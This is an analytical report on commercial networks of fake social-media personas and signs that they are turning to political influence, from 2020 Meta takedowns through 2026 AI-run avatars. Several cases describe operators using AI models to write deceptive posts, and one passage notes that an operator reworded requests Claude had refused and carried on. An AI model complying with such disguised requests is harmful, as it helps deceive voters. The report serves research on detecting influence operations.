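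The calculation is rough because the percentages pool all posts, and a few busy networks dominate them. It also overstates the indicator's value. Meta's staff included a financial network only if it had posted about American politics, so the 36 exclude every spam network that posted only about other topics, such as recipes or football. A real monitor would also watch those networks, and including them would lower the 27% starting point. States ran some of the 13 political networks as propaganda from the beginning, so the chance that a political post marks a conversion must be lower still. On Instagram the ratio was 0.75, so a political post there made a financial motive slightly more likely.

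One-sided political content is also an unreliable sign that a commercial network has turned to political influence. The North Macedonian clickbait network with 154 accounts mentioned Trump more than eight times as often as Biden, while Rally Forge, which a pro-Trump group was paying, mentioned Trump four times as often as Biden. The clickbait network presumably looked more partisan because it had tested what its readers clicked on.

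Where a network's links lead may be a more useful sign of its motive. Most of the financial networks sent people to websites full of advertisements, often with copied articles. Rally Forge's fake personas mainly argued in comment sections, where there was nothing to sell. Meta also told the researchers that financial operators usually post in bulk and put little effort into their false identities, while influence operations try to imitate real people closely. Neither difference is reliable, since some of the financial groups did invent American personas, and a political client might also want advertising income. Appel and colleagues do not report how many of the political networks linked to advertising sites, so nobody can calculate a ratio from the study.

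### The takedowns that Meta did not announce

The financial networks are the obvious comparison group for estimating likelihood ratios, but little about them is public. Meta published a report on each of the 13 political networks and none on the 36 financial ones. The academics asked Meta to describe all 36 financial networks, and Meta replied that its investigators did not have the resources. It described the eight with the largest audiences, and notes survive on three more whose data it had mostly deleted. The other 25 are known only by country, size, dates and topic counts.

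The list of 36 networks is incomplete. An informal team inside Meta compiled it in 2020, and it omits anything Meta's automated systems removed. The academics could not check whether the team had missed any networks. University researchers can apply to use the study's data, but the data only give totals for each network over the study period, so they would not show whether a network had, for example, sold diet pills in 2019.

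The removal dates are also a misleading guide to when clickbait networks turn to politics. Meta took down 17 of the 36 financial networks in October 2020, the month before the vote, but that may only reflect when its team was looking.

Appel and colleagues think someone could conceivably sell accounts built for profit or use them for political ends, but they document no such case among the 36 financially motivated networks. Meta sorted networks by motive, so if it had noticed that a clickbait network had found a political client, it would probably have placed that network among the 13 instead. The absence of conversions from the financial group is therefore not evidence that conversion is rare.

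### Whether the motive matters to voters

Appel and colleagues argue that platforms and researchers should scrutinise every deceptive network that discusses politics, whatever its aim. Politically and financially motivated networks reached similar people, who were older and more conservative than Facebook users in general, spent more time on the site and saw more material from untrustworthy sources. A false story that changes someone's mind about a candidate has the same effect whether its author wanted votes or advertising money.

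This is a good reason to monitor both kinds of network, but it does not mean that their audiences are comparable. Many of the 27.7 million people whom the financial networks reached saw parenting memes or religious posts. Users also reshared Rally Forge's posts 4.9 million times, compared with fewer than a million times for all 36 financial networks together. The study left out Rally Forge's comments, so the reshare count understates its activity.

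There is little evidence on the networks' effects. Appel and colleagues looked for networks that at least 500 of their survey participants had seen between 24 September and election day. Only two qualified, the comedy-page group from Kosovo and the North Macedonian network with 154 accounts. People who had seen their posts were worse at telling true news from false, had less faith in the election's legitimacy and clicked on more partisan news. After the researchers adjusted for age, party, earlier opinions and similar factors, only two of the twelve differences remained statistically significant, and an unmeasured difference between the groups could easily explain both. They conclude that the results do not show whether the posts influenced people. Both networks were financially motivated, so the survey could not test whether politically motivated ones affect voters differently.

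## Firms that sell AI-run personas to political clients

The clickbait operators of 2020 made money from readers, while other firms charge clients to spread messages through fake personas. Rally Forge, an early firm of this kind, had teenagers copy messages from a shared document. Newer firms use software to write the messages and run many of the accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed influence sold as a service among the main trends.

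These firms leave few of the traces seen in earlier cases. Nobody sells an account, so there is no resale notice or new name. The personas seldom have an audience to abandon. Only the client and the instructions change, so followers learn of the change only when the new message appears. Any earlier sign is likely to be in the firm's own paperwork or in the records of the company whose AI it uses.

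### Team Jorge and its avatar software

In the summer of 2022, an undercover Radio France journalist told an Israeli consultant known only as "Jorge" that he represented an African leader who wanted to delay or cancel an election. Jorge asked for about €6 million. Journalists from two Israeli newspapers soon joined the investigation. Andrzejewski (2023) described their meetings with Jorge in *Team Jorge*, written for Forbidden Stories, a consortium that continues the work of murdered journalists.

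Jorge demonstrated a program called AIMS (Advanced Impact Media Solutions), which he said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and other sites. Some had their own Amazon accounts. A user typed in keywords and chose a positive, negative or neutral tone. When Jorge entered "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby" and asked for ten negative tweets, the program produced them in twelve seconds. The English was poor, and one tweet complained about the rule of "President Brother Déby". An associate said that one operator could run 300 profiles.

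At the reporters' request, Jorge agreed to test his network by spreading a rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on the internet, had died. The reporters used the accounts that pushed the rumour's hashtag, along with avatars visible in Jorge's presentations, to trace about 2,000 profiles and some 20 earlier campaigns. Most of the campaigns concerned commercial disputes, according to reporting quoted by Risky Business, a security newsletter, but one concerned an election in Senegal. In 2021 the avatars attacked a British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over false Covid test results. Some of the same avatars had smeared a Hong Kong businessman with a stake in a Panamanian port the year before.

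An outsider could have noticed that the same fake persona held strong views on both subjects. That would have revealed that the network was for hire, but not who would hire it next. Commercial work came first in some of these campaigns, but Jorge had been selling election services since at least 2015, so the Senegalese job was probably routine rather than a change of business.

The best early evidence was in private emails. In 2015 an employee of Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, told its director that Jorge was Tal Hanan, head of Demoman International. Hanan had sent the consultancy a brochure offering election work, priced at $160,000 for the first eight weeks. In 2017 he offered it a "Semi-Auto Avatar creation and network deployment system". These documents predate the undercover meetings by five years or more, but only the recipients could have warned others.

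Hanan denied any wrongdoing. He claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, but nobody has been able to verify this. Risky Business thought even 30,000 personas were not many if they kept moving between issues and continents.

### Agencies that advertise shops and politicians

Companies that do ordinary marketing have since entered the same business using general-purpose AI models. In 2024 OpenAI exposed Stoic, an Israeli firm that had used OpenAI's models to write articles, comments and biographies for fake people. KQED reported that some of the activity targeted elections in India. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

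In Anthropic's first published case, from spring 2025, an unidentified operator ran about 100 personas on Facebook and X and used Claude to help decide when each should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The clients' aims had little in common. Some personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, while others supported politicians in Kenya or Albania. OpenAI (2025) later linked the operation to an actor it had written about in 2024 under the name "A2Z", so the operator had probably switched AI providers.

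Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, combined politics with commercial work more openly. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) described how the company used ChatGPT to analyse posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each. From mid-February 2025, about three months before the country's midterm elections, five TikTok channels posted identical videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts then commented on the videos, praising Marcos or mocking Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the operation and, less often, ordinary marketing copy. OpenAI took this mixture as a sign that Comm&Sense was a public relations firm with several clients. It banned the company's ChatGPT accounts, and the company apparently tried several times to return.

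The people behind the "Stop News" operation, apparently a Russian marketing company, resumed work after OpenAI exposed them in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new content aimed at Africa and Britain, as well as adverts, some of them for gambling. The group also made videos with other companies' AI tools.

A Kenyan marketer used the same method for retail brands and for politics. Using the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", the marketer gave Claude a subject, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Some batches praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was breaking up before the 2027 general election. For retail brands, the marketer reused the template word for word and added a link to every fifth post. Anthropic thought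 the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement.

This case comes closest to a commercial persona business turning political, but Anthropic did not report which kind of work came first, so it is impossible to measure how early any warning came. The template shows the method of deception, which is the same for commercial products and politicians. The prompts therefore pointed to political work only once their subject was political.

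### A French agency and 70 invented newsrooms

Anthropic also traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites' addresses were registered within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the stories. Claude wrote original articles and rewrote real ones for different audiences, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists.

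Anthropic concluded that the network's politics depended on who was paying. That may be right, but Anthropic could not confirm any customers. The agency wrote the articles to rank well in search engines, but an operator who wanted only traffic would do the same. Opposite versions of a story could just as easily be meant for two groups of readers as for two clients.

The best evidence that the network had a paying client concerns the Democratic Republic of Congo. Only 318 articles, fewer than 4% of the total, were about the country, but they usually supported its government. Most of the fake accounts that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo, and an agency seeking traffic would have had little reason to concentrate its fake followers there. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about Congo's conflict with Rwanda within three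 minutes of each other. The client could have been a company, a political group or a government, but Anthropic found no evidence of government direction.

An outsider could have seen the burst of new sites and accounts before that day. Most of the accounts were created in June and July, so they were six weeks to three months old by then. But the outsider would first have had to connect sites that looked unrelated. Their shared hosting made this possible, though an advertising agency might well launch many sites at once for an ordinary campaign.

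### The Malaysian platform

The most ambitious of these products was a platform for Malaysian politics, which its makers built with Claude and marketed as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It used census data and millions of voter records to sort the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, each of which went through a "warm-up" period to look genuine. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse published rewritten articles from real Malaysian outlets and from Russian and Chinese state media, without naming the state sources. The operators also produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civic groups.

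The makers publicly presented the platform as a defence against disinformation. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company denied any involvement, knowledge or approval, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It said it was investigating whether people formerly associated with it had used its name, and that it would file a criminal complaint against those responsible.

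The customer is also unknown. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, but anyone who wanted to please him or impress a possible buyer could have made it. Anthropic found that the actor had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but found no evidence that it got one. The MCMC is also investigating the affair. In late November, Morden (2026) reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* that the MCMC had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied. But if the company or anyone using its name did approach the MCMC, the regulator's own files may contain the offer.

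### How many people the personas reached

Anthropic and OpenAI rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further. The Philippine, French and Malaysian operations were in Category Two, which in these cases meant content appeared in several places with no sign that many real people picked it up. The Kenyan campaign was in Category One.

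| Operator | Fake accounts | Who exposed it | Response from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Jorge | 30,000 claimed; about 2,000 traced | Undercover reporters | No reliable measure |
| Unidentified operator, 2025 | About 100 | Anthropic | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
| Comm&Sense, Philippines | Five channels and dozens of commenters | OpenAI | Fewer than ten likes, replies or shares for any comment found |
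| LKM Company, France | About 70 outlet accounts and more than 250 commenters | Anthropic | Little visible engagement |
| Kenyan marketer | Not given | Anthropic, after a tip from OpenAI | None outside the network and local influencers |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 | Anthropic | No evidence of a real audience |

Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps an operation produce more material and translate it better, but does not solve the problem of reaching an audience. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the operations that reached the most real people belonged to state media, which already had radio and television audiences.

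These firms can stay in business despite poor results because their clients may never find out. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that counted likes and views, and one recorded millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify the figures, and the operators could create views themselves. Comm&Sense had ChatGPT write statistical analyses for its pitches. A politician who sees figures like these may renew the contract, so low real engagement is a weak reason to expect the market to shrink.

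### Bulk sellers without a known political client

Some companies openly sell fake influencers in bulk. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* described Doublespeed, a startup funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its website offered to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". AI created the accounts and posts, people did about the last 5% of the work, and real phones published the posts so that the accounts would look human to platforms. According to a 2025 summary of the article, the service cost $1,500 to $7,500 a month, and the company said it did not support political efforts.

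None of the reporting on Doublespeed documents a political customer. A hacker who got into its systems in autumn 2025 found at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts promoting products, often without the required advertising label. The hacker could also control more than 1,000 phones, according to the account quoted in Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked*. The hacker reported the weakness on 31 October and still had access when the story appeared.

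404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* later described an intruder who tried to make the accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". It was at least the second break-in. A seller's promise to refuse political work gives no protection if an intruder can take over the whole network and keep every face, name and follower. The accounts would then be stolen for political use, like the hacked accounts Spamouflage has used, but a monitor could not predict this from the accounts or the company's client list.

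Surveillance companies can also hold unused personas. In June 2026 Anthropic banned the account of an actor working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. It found a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, along with more than 255 synthetic accounts that it thought the actor was stockpiling for later use. Claude had written posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. But Anthropic also described the account names as part of a synthetic training set and did not think anyone had used the accounts in an operation. They may have been test data for the profiling software, in which case they are weak evidence of future influence work.

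### Contracts, registers and sales brochures

Sales documents gave the earliest warning in several of these cases. In February 2023, more than three years before Anthropic banned the account, reporters described S2T's products after finding a company brochure among leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private chat groups. Hanan's 2015 brochure was similarly explicit. However, some of what a firm advertises may not exist.

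Company registers help connect a product with its owners. The Turkish trade registry lists two people as equal owners of BBS Bilisim, but this could mislead investigators if someone else ran the platform under the company's name. Registers also don't show whether a company plans to use fake personas.

Tenders can reveal a state customer before the work begins. Anthropic found that a China-based actor planning to use bots against Uyghur journalists had also drafted tender documents and brochures for Chinese government clients. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the actor was a state security contractor. The company in OpenAI's June 2026 case had similar clients, and its staff uploaded to ChatGPT a report on their strategy for influencing public opinion. Public procurement records could supply such evidence without access to anyone's AI account. But an agency that wants deniability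 is unlikely to advertise for fake voters, and might instead ask for "public opinion monitoring", which many honest firms also sell.

Payments are better evidence of a client than any post, but few are as public as those to Rally Forge. The reporters who exposed Hanan could not always identify the clients behind his avatars' campaigns. One intermediary, asked about a story that Hanan had presented as his own work, told them such deals pass through people who do not know the final client.

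Recruitment can also leave traces, although the published accounts of these firms do not credit a job advert with exposing any of them. An advert can look harmless if the employer hides the job's purpose even from its staff. In a Russian campaign that OpenAI described in October 2026, the operators set up a false research centre and hired people in Latin America, who apparently did the research in good faith (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

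### What the AI provider can see

A social media platform usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating, but the provider of an AI model may see the planning, the choice of targets and the drafts. Anthropic could read the Kenyan marketer's instruction to make 50 tweets look spontaneous, while a reader on X saw only the tweets. Such instructions are the closest thing to a record of intent in these cases.

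A user who connects fake accounts with a warm-up period to voter records, as the operator of the Malaysian platform did, is very probably preparing political deception. Separately, the accounts could serve a shop and the records could serve an honest campaign. Requests that follow a refusal can also be a warning sign. Claude refused several of that operator's requests, once after identifying a document as material for political defamation, and the operator reworded them in milder terms and carried on. A provider that tracks what users ask for after a refusal could notice this before the finished product is in use.

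A provider can't see what happens to content after it leaves its service, so Anthropic needed public records and information from other companies to find out. Operators also hide behind VPNs and multiple accounts; one fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts on Claude. Operators can move to a competitor, which is why the tip from OpenAI mattered in Kenya. If they download a model and run it themselves, no provider has any logs.

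Outsiders must also take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic published web addresses and account names that other investigators can check, but the conversations that link the Malaysian platform to a company in Istanbul are in its own files. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how many marketers asked for 50 casual-sounding tweets about a shop and never asked for 50 about a minister. Without that number, it is unknown how strongly such a request signals a turn to politics.

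## AI-generated Trump supporters before the 2026 US midterms

AI companies exposed the Kenyan and Philippine marketers because they could read the marketers' requests. Nobody has published a similar record for the AI-generated Trump supporters who appeared on TikTok before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media* (Hsu, 2026) reported on 18 April that The New York Times had found at least 304 such accounts since January.

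### The same lines from different faces

In three videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each say, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." All three videos have the caption "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!" In one week, ten accounts posted women in military fatigues who all recited another line in the same unnatural rhythm. Some characters appeared on several accounts, including a woman in a purple top who used a wheelchair. Several accounts also followed one another.

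Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than half a million views. Bots may have inflated these numbers, but researchers who read the comments thought that many users took the avatars for real people. Trump himself reposted a video in which a platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. The avatar spoke with a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts, on 15 January, but had an American accent by the next day.

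Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson of Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine on YouTube. None of these searches turned up a similar left-leaning network. *Fervent and fake*, an AFP story published in The Star, mentioned anti-Trump AI accounts, including a Facebook page that showed the president riding a tricycle through rubbish, but didn't describe them as a linked group.

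On nearly all the accounts, the oldest visible video was less than a year old. The accounts themselves may be older, since an operator could have bought old accounts and deleted their videos. TikTok can check when an account was created and what it used to post, but the reporters could not.

### Four explanations for one set of accounts

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers were using them to collect engagement, and said it was removing them. TikTok has better evidence than outsiders because it can compare logins and devices. But it published none of it, and it has a reason to prefer a finding of ordinary spam to one of a political operation it had missed. It also can't see payments made outside its platform, so a marketing firm with a political client might look just like a spammer.

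Daniel Schiff, who runs GRAIL with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, told AFP that many of the operators were "using politics as a means rather than an end". This is similar to TikTok's view, but other operators may have had a different purpose, and more than one operator may have run the 304 accounts.

The Republican National Committee said it was not involved, but its denial does not cover candidates, outside groups or wealthy supporters, who can also hire someone to run fake accounts. Rally Forge's client for its 2020 election work, for example, was a nonprofit.

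Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought the accounts were trying to create an illusion of consensus. Hsu also said many appeared intent on changing opinions. The evidence is mostly that the posts were numerous and one-sided, as were those of the clickbait networks of 2020. In the posts that Hsu and AFP quoted, the accounts asked for followers and comments, but never for a vote in a particular race.

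Some of the evidence fits every explanation. Hsu followed one account from its first posts in early February. Its character's appearance changed six times over 37 videos, with the hair becoming blond and the eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff suggested that operators might be adjusting avatars to appeal to particular audiences. A political client would want that, but so would someone selling skin cream. Mirko Ceselkoski's students in Veles tested their advertisements against each other in much the same way.

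The cost of the videos does not help identify who ran the accounts either. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, which sells fake influencers in bulk, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make. At that price, the 37 videos would have cost $37 to $111, which a student, a shop or a government could afford. Lakhani also said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had asked Doublespeed for political work. He said it had refused, but that many other companies were accepting such contracts. He sells this kind of service and named no clients, so he may be overstating the demand. If his account is roughly right, there were political buyers for accounts like these in April, whoever was running them.

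### Creams, tours, artwork and a soldier

The sales links are the best evidence of a commercial motive. Some accounts sold hair-removal cream or tours to China, and several looked like the start of romance scams. Their operators mixed political posts with sport, religion and entertainment. AFP found a pro-Trump avatar on Instagram whose profile led to a shop selling Trump-themed artwork for up to $500. A propagandist could add a shop as cover, but a group that only wanted to influence votes would have little reason to advertise hair-removal cream.

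The most popular avatar was "Jessica Foster", the AI-generated soldier whose account Joan Donovan feared could become part of a propaganda "bot army". The first video appeared on Thanksgiving 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the account had more than a million followers within four months, while AFP put the figure at nearly a million when the account was suspended. The profile linked first to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography, and later to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models. In *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) counted ten accounts that worked this way, with nearly 3 million followers between them, including two that posed as police officers.

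The payment sites may know who the operators are. In March, OnlyFans told Craig Silverman that Foster's account belonged to a creator whose identity documents it had checked. The account's pictures seemed to show a real woman with her face hidden. A week later, the company told The Washington Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rules, which require every creator to be a verified adult. So someone probably gave OnlyFans a name, though it could have been a helper's. Fanvue declined to share any information. Outside investigators at least know which company to ask when an avatar has a sales link, but not when it only praises Trump.

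In a similar case, "Sam", the Indian student behind "Emily Hart", did talk to a reporter. Sam made a few thousand dollars a month, according to ThePrint, and Instagram has since banned the account. This supports the profit explanation, but known operators are a biased sample because a student with a side business is much more likely to talk to a reporter than a political contractor.

### War news and a network that changed its mind

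An observer in April 2026 could have compared the avatars with two other networks whose operators were unknown. In March, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described 26 channels in Russian and English that imitated news programmes. AI generated the scripts and voices, and five channels had AI-generated presenters. Most of the stories summarised real events, but the operators mixed in invented claims, such as that the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed.

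The channels had almost 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them on one channel. The lifetime total includes views the older channels received before they turned to war news, so the war videos may have had far fewer. The operators created several channels in clusters in the spring and summer of 2025. Others were much older, one dating from 2007, and DFRLab thought someone might have repurposed them in 2025.

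Several channels covered the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched to Ukraine at about the same time. Some later moved on to unrest in Iran. Eight channels stopped and resumed posting at the same times. DFRLab thought the pattern was consistent with testing which conflict drew the most viewers. Advertisements ran on the videos, but the researchers could not tell whether the channel owners received any of the money. Invented Russian victories might also suit Moscow, but no published evidence connects it to the channels.

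The second network posted only text. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) described at least 400 X accounts that used a language model to reword the same message, so that no two posts were identical and software that searches for duplicates would miss them. Every post was a reply to someone outside the network, often within 5 to 15 minutes. None contained a link, so the accounts were not obviously selling anything. They posted mostly on weekdays during American office hours. One account published an error message that matched word for word a response the investigators later got from Google's Gemini model.

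The accounts' political message changed more than once. Just before the 2024 presidential election, some posed as voters disappointed in Kamala Harris, some said they would not vote, and others supported Trump. From January 2025 the accounts mostly praised the new administration, especially the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. In May and June about 140 of them praised officials for promising to release the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department announced on 7 July that it would not release a client list, some of the 140 defended the decision and others attacked Trump.

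In a network with human writers, a switch like this would suggest new instructions or a new client, as when Rally Forge's left-wing personas began posting about trophy hunting. Alethea's simpler explanation was that the language model was repeating whatever other users were saying. The best evidence for this is that the same accounts both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow. The operator may also have wanted reactions from either side. Alethea did not identify the operator. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

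The table compares all three networks with the kinds of sign that came before political use in older cases.

| Sign | Pro-Trump avatars | YouTube war channels | PromptPasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| New audience | One avatar's accent changed overnight | Moved from one regional conflict to another | None reported |
| New content | None visible, but operators may have deleted older videos | Several channels changed subject together | From mixed views to praise, then a split |
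| New owner | None reported | Possible for the older channels | None reported |
| Silence | None reported | Eight channels paused and resumed together | Quieter from 19 December 2024 to 14 January 2025; one cluster paused in late June |
| Batch of new accounts | Likely, but creation dates unknown | Clusters in spring and summer 2025 | Many accounts created on the same dates |

An analyst who only counted signs would have ranked the YouTube channels as the most likely to turn to political influence, although advertising income is enough to explain everything they did. The avatars would have ranked last, because most of the signs depend on a visible change and the avatars had been praising Trump since their first visible posts.

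### From April to election day

By early December 2026 nobody appears to have publicly identified who ran the 304 accounts, and no published report describes a campaign or a state taking them over. It is also unclear how many of them TikTok removed. YouTube said it was closing channels that broke its spam rules. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that TikTok announced in July that it would test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine.

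Other operators used the same formula. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described "ghost creators", a video business in which paid actors performed AI-written scripts. Its nearly identical clips attacked Democrats and reached millions of viewers. The actors repeated the script for money, so identical wording shows a common supplier but not a political purpose.

A network closer in size to the one from April began posting on 7 August, during trade talks between Canada and the United States. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) counted 293 accounts, 257 of them on TikTok. The operators took videos of real influencers and changed the lip movements and voices. An American woman's video about dating as a Christian became a speech about Canadian job losses. By 4 November, the day after the midterms, the network had posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million views, and its output had grown from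 two videos a day to 108. All the accounts were still online a week later, despite TikTok's plan to test better detection.

Steel found no visible way for the network to make money. The posting times did not fit North American time zones, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings, but the operator and purpose are unknown. The lack of sales links makes profit a less likely motive than it was for the April avatars, but the operator could still be building accounts to sell. The content does not make the purpose clear either. Within a week, one account used the same stolen face to predict Canada's economic collapse and to celebrate its future without the United States. The aim might have been to divide Canadians or to test what gets clicks.

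### Celebrities who never spoke

Researchers did attribute another campaign before the vote. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts on X carried videos, all with CNN's logo, in which Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and other celebrities appeared to call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them. Two days later, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka, a Russian network that disguises its stories as the work of Western media. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, had identified the accounts.

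The view counts were largely fake. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining views, with almost no likes. Purchased views would produce this pattern, so the Russian operators may have been customers of the same trade that serves shops and cryptocurrency scams, although Bloomberg reported only that they deployed bots.

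A second Russian operation, Storm-1516, specialises in staged videos. On 20 October an X account with few followers, created in September, posted two fake videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots shared the videos at once, and about twelve hours later three accounts with large followings posted one of them. That video had about 857,000 views within a day. Linvill and several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, and X suspended the account that first posted them.

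On 21 October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, described a classified report on Russian efforts to discredit candidates. The public has only their summary. The day before the election, Shalev could find no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency, according to *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (2026). The cybersecurity agency had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, before the government closed several units that tracked foreign influence. This time it did not answer reporters' questions, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The case for Russian responsibility therefore rests mostly on outside researchers and two lawmakers from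 the targeted party.

No published report documents any earlier commercial use of these accounts. The first Storm-1516 account was a month old. Matryoshka's operators invent profiles of ordinary people, media outlets and think tanks, and they have also used stolen accounts, many taken from American journalists, academics and filmmakers, as Arab News reported from Clemson's research. The stolen accounts had belonged to real people with careers rather than to sellers of products.

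Linvill told NPR that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread false stories, much as a shoe company would pay them to promote shoes. One of the three large accounts that shared the Talarico video had advertised for paid partnerships on X, and researchers said all three had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories. NPR did not report that anyone paid them to share this video. If someone did, this would be the closest case in the 2026 election to a commercial account working for a state, and the account would not have needed a new owner, name or audience.

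### What an observer could say in April

Researchers attributed the Russian videos within days, but after more than seven months no one has named the people behind the avatars. The Russian videos were easier to attribute because investigators already knew the operations behind them. Linvill recognised the accounts that shared the October videos because they had shared Storm-1516's work before. NPR also reported that the same operations had targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere earlier in the year. An analyst worried about American voters in the summer would have learned more from those European campaigns than from any AI-generated woman on TikTok. However, investigators who rely on past activity find known operations much more easily than new ones.

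In April an observer could be confident that many of the avatar accounts were fake and shared either an operator or a supplier of templates. The more likely motive was profit. Most of the deceptive networks that Meta caught around the 2020 election were trying to make money. That is only a rough guide to TikTok, but the creams, tours and romance scams also suggested that the accounts were run for money.

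The evidence did not justify saying that a foreign government or the Republican Party was responsible. Stilted English and a disappearing accent suggest an operator abroad, but such an operator need not work for a government. The Macedonian clickbait of 2016 also came from abroad, and Sam was in India. The evidence also did not justify predicting that the accounts would later work for a client. Lakhani's remarks suggested that buyers existed, and Donovan's warning about the soldier described a real possibility, but neither showed how often such accounts are transferred for political use.

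TikTok's reassurance also went beyond its evidence if readers took it as a forecast, because a review in April could at most show what the accounts had done so far. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's advice to expect such posts in feeds before the midterms was sounder, because it applied no matter who was paying.

If TikTok removed the accounts as it said it would, the outcome can't show who was right, because the accounts had no chance to become a political operation by November. Outsiders could have learned more if TikTok had published the accounts' creation dates, deleted videos and links before the takedown.

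## Which precursors came first, and how much warning they gave

The table compares seven signs across the cases. Two of them involve creation dates and deleted posts, which TikTok did not publish for the 2026 avatars. Lead time ends at an account's first political post for a client or a state, or at a particular campaign or vote if the operators were already doing political work.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Lead time | Who could have seen it | Do profit-seeking networks show it? |
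|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience pivot | Hong Kong archive; Spamouflage accounts that moved from Mandarin to English | None before the first political post; about 18 months before the 2024 US vote | Anyone who read the older posts | Yes: "Emily Hart", the YouTube war channels |
| Content retooling and deletion | Hong Kong archive; Turkey 2015; the Saudi rumour account; Rally Forge | Usually none for new content; unknown for deletion | Anyone, for new posts; only people with stored copies, for deleted ones | Yes: the Veles sites, the war channels |
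| Ownership transfer | Hong Kong archive; Turkey 2015; Spamouflage's Facebook Pages | Nearly seven months for one Hong Kong account, if its 2016 buyer worked for the operation | Buyer and seller; sometimes people watching the marketplaces | Yes, probably in most sales |
| Dormancy and revival | Hong Kong archive; Spamouflage; Rally Forge | Silences of three weeks to nine years, with no hint of when they would end | Anyone already watching the account | Yes: the accounts stockpiled in Pakistan |
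| Batch creation | Russia 2011; Hong Kong archive; Rally Forge; the French agency | Six weeks to three months for the French agency; 20 months before the Hong Kong campaign, but after the same network's first political posts | The platform; outsiders where creation dates are public | Yes: the war channels |
| Renaming | Turkey 2015; "Fight for Spain"; Spamouflage | Days before the vote in Turkey; three weeks of harmless names in Spain | Anyone with the account's ID or a record of its old name | Yes: the Polish loan page |
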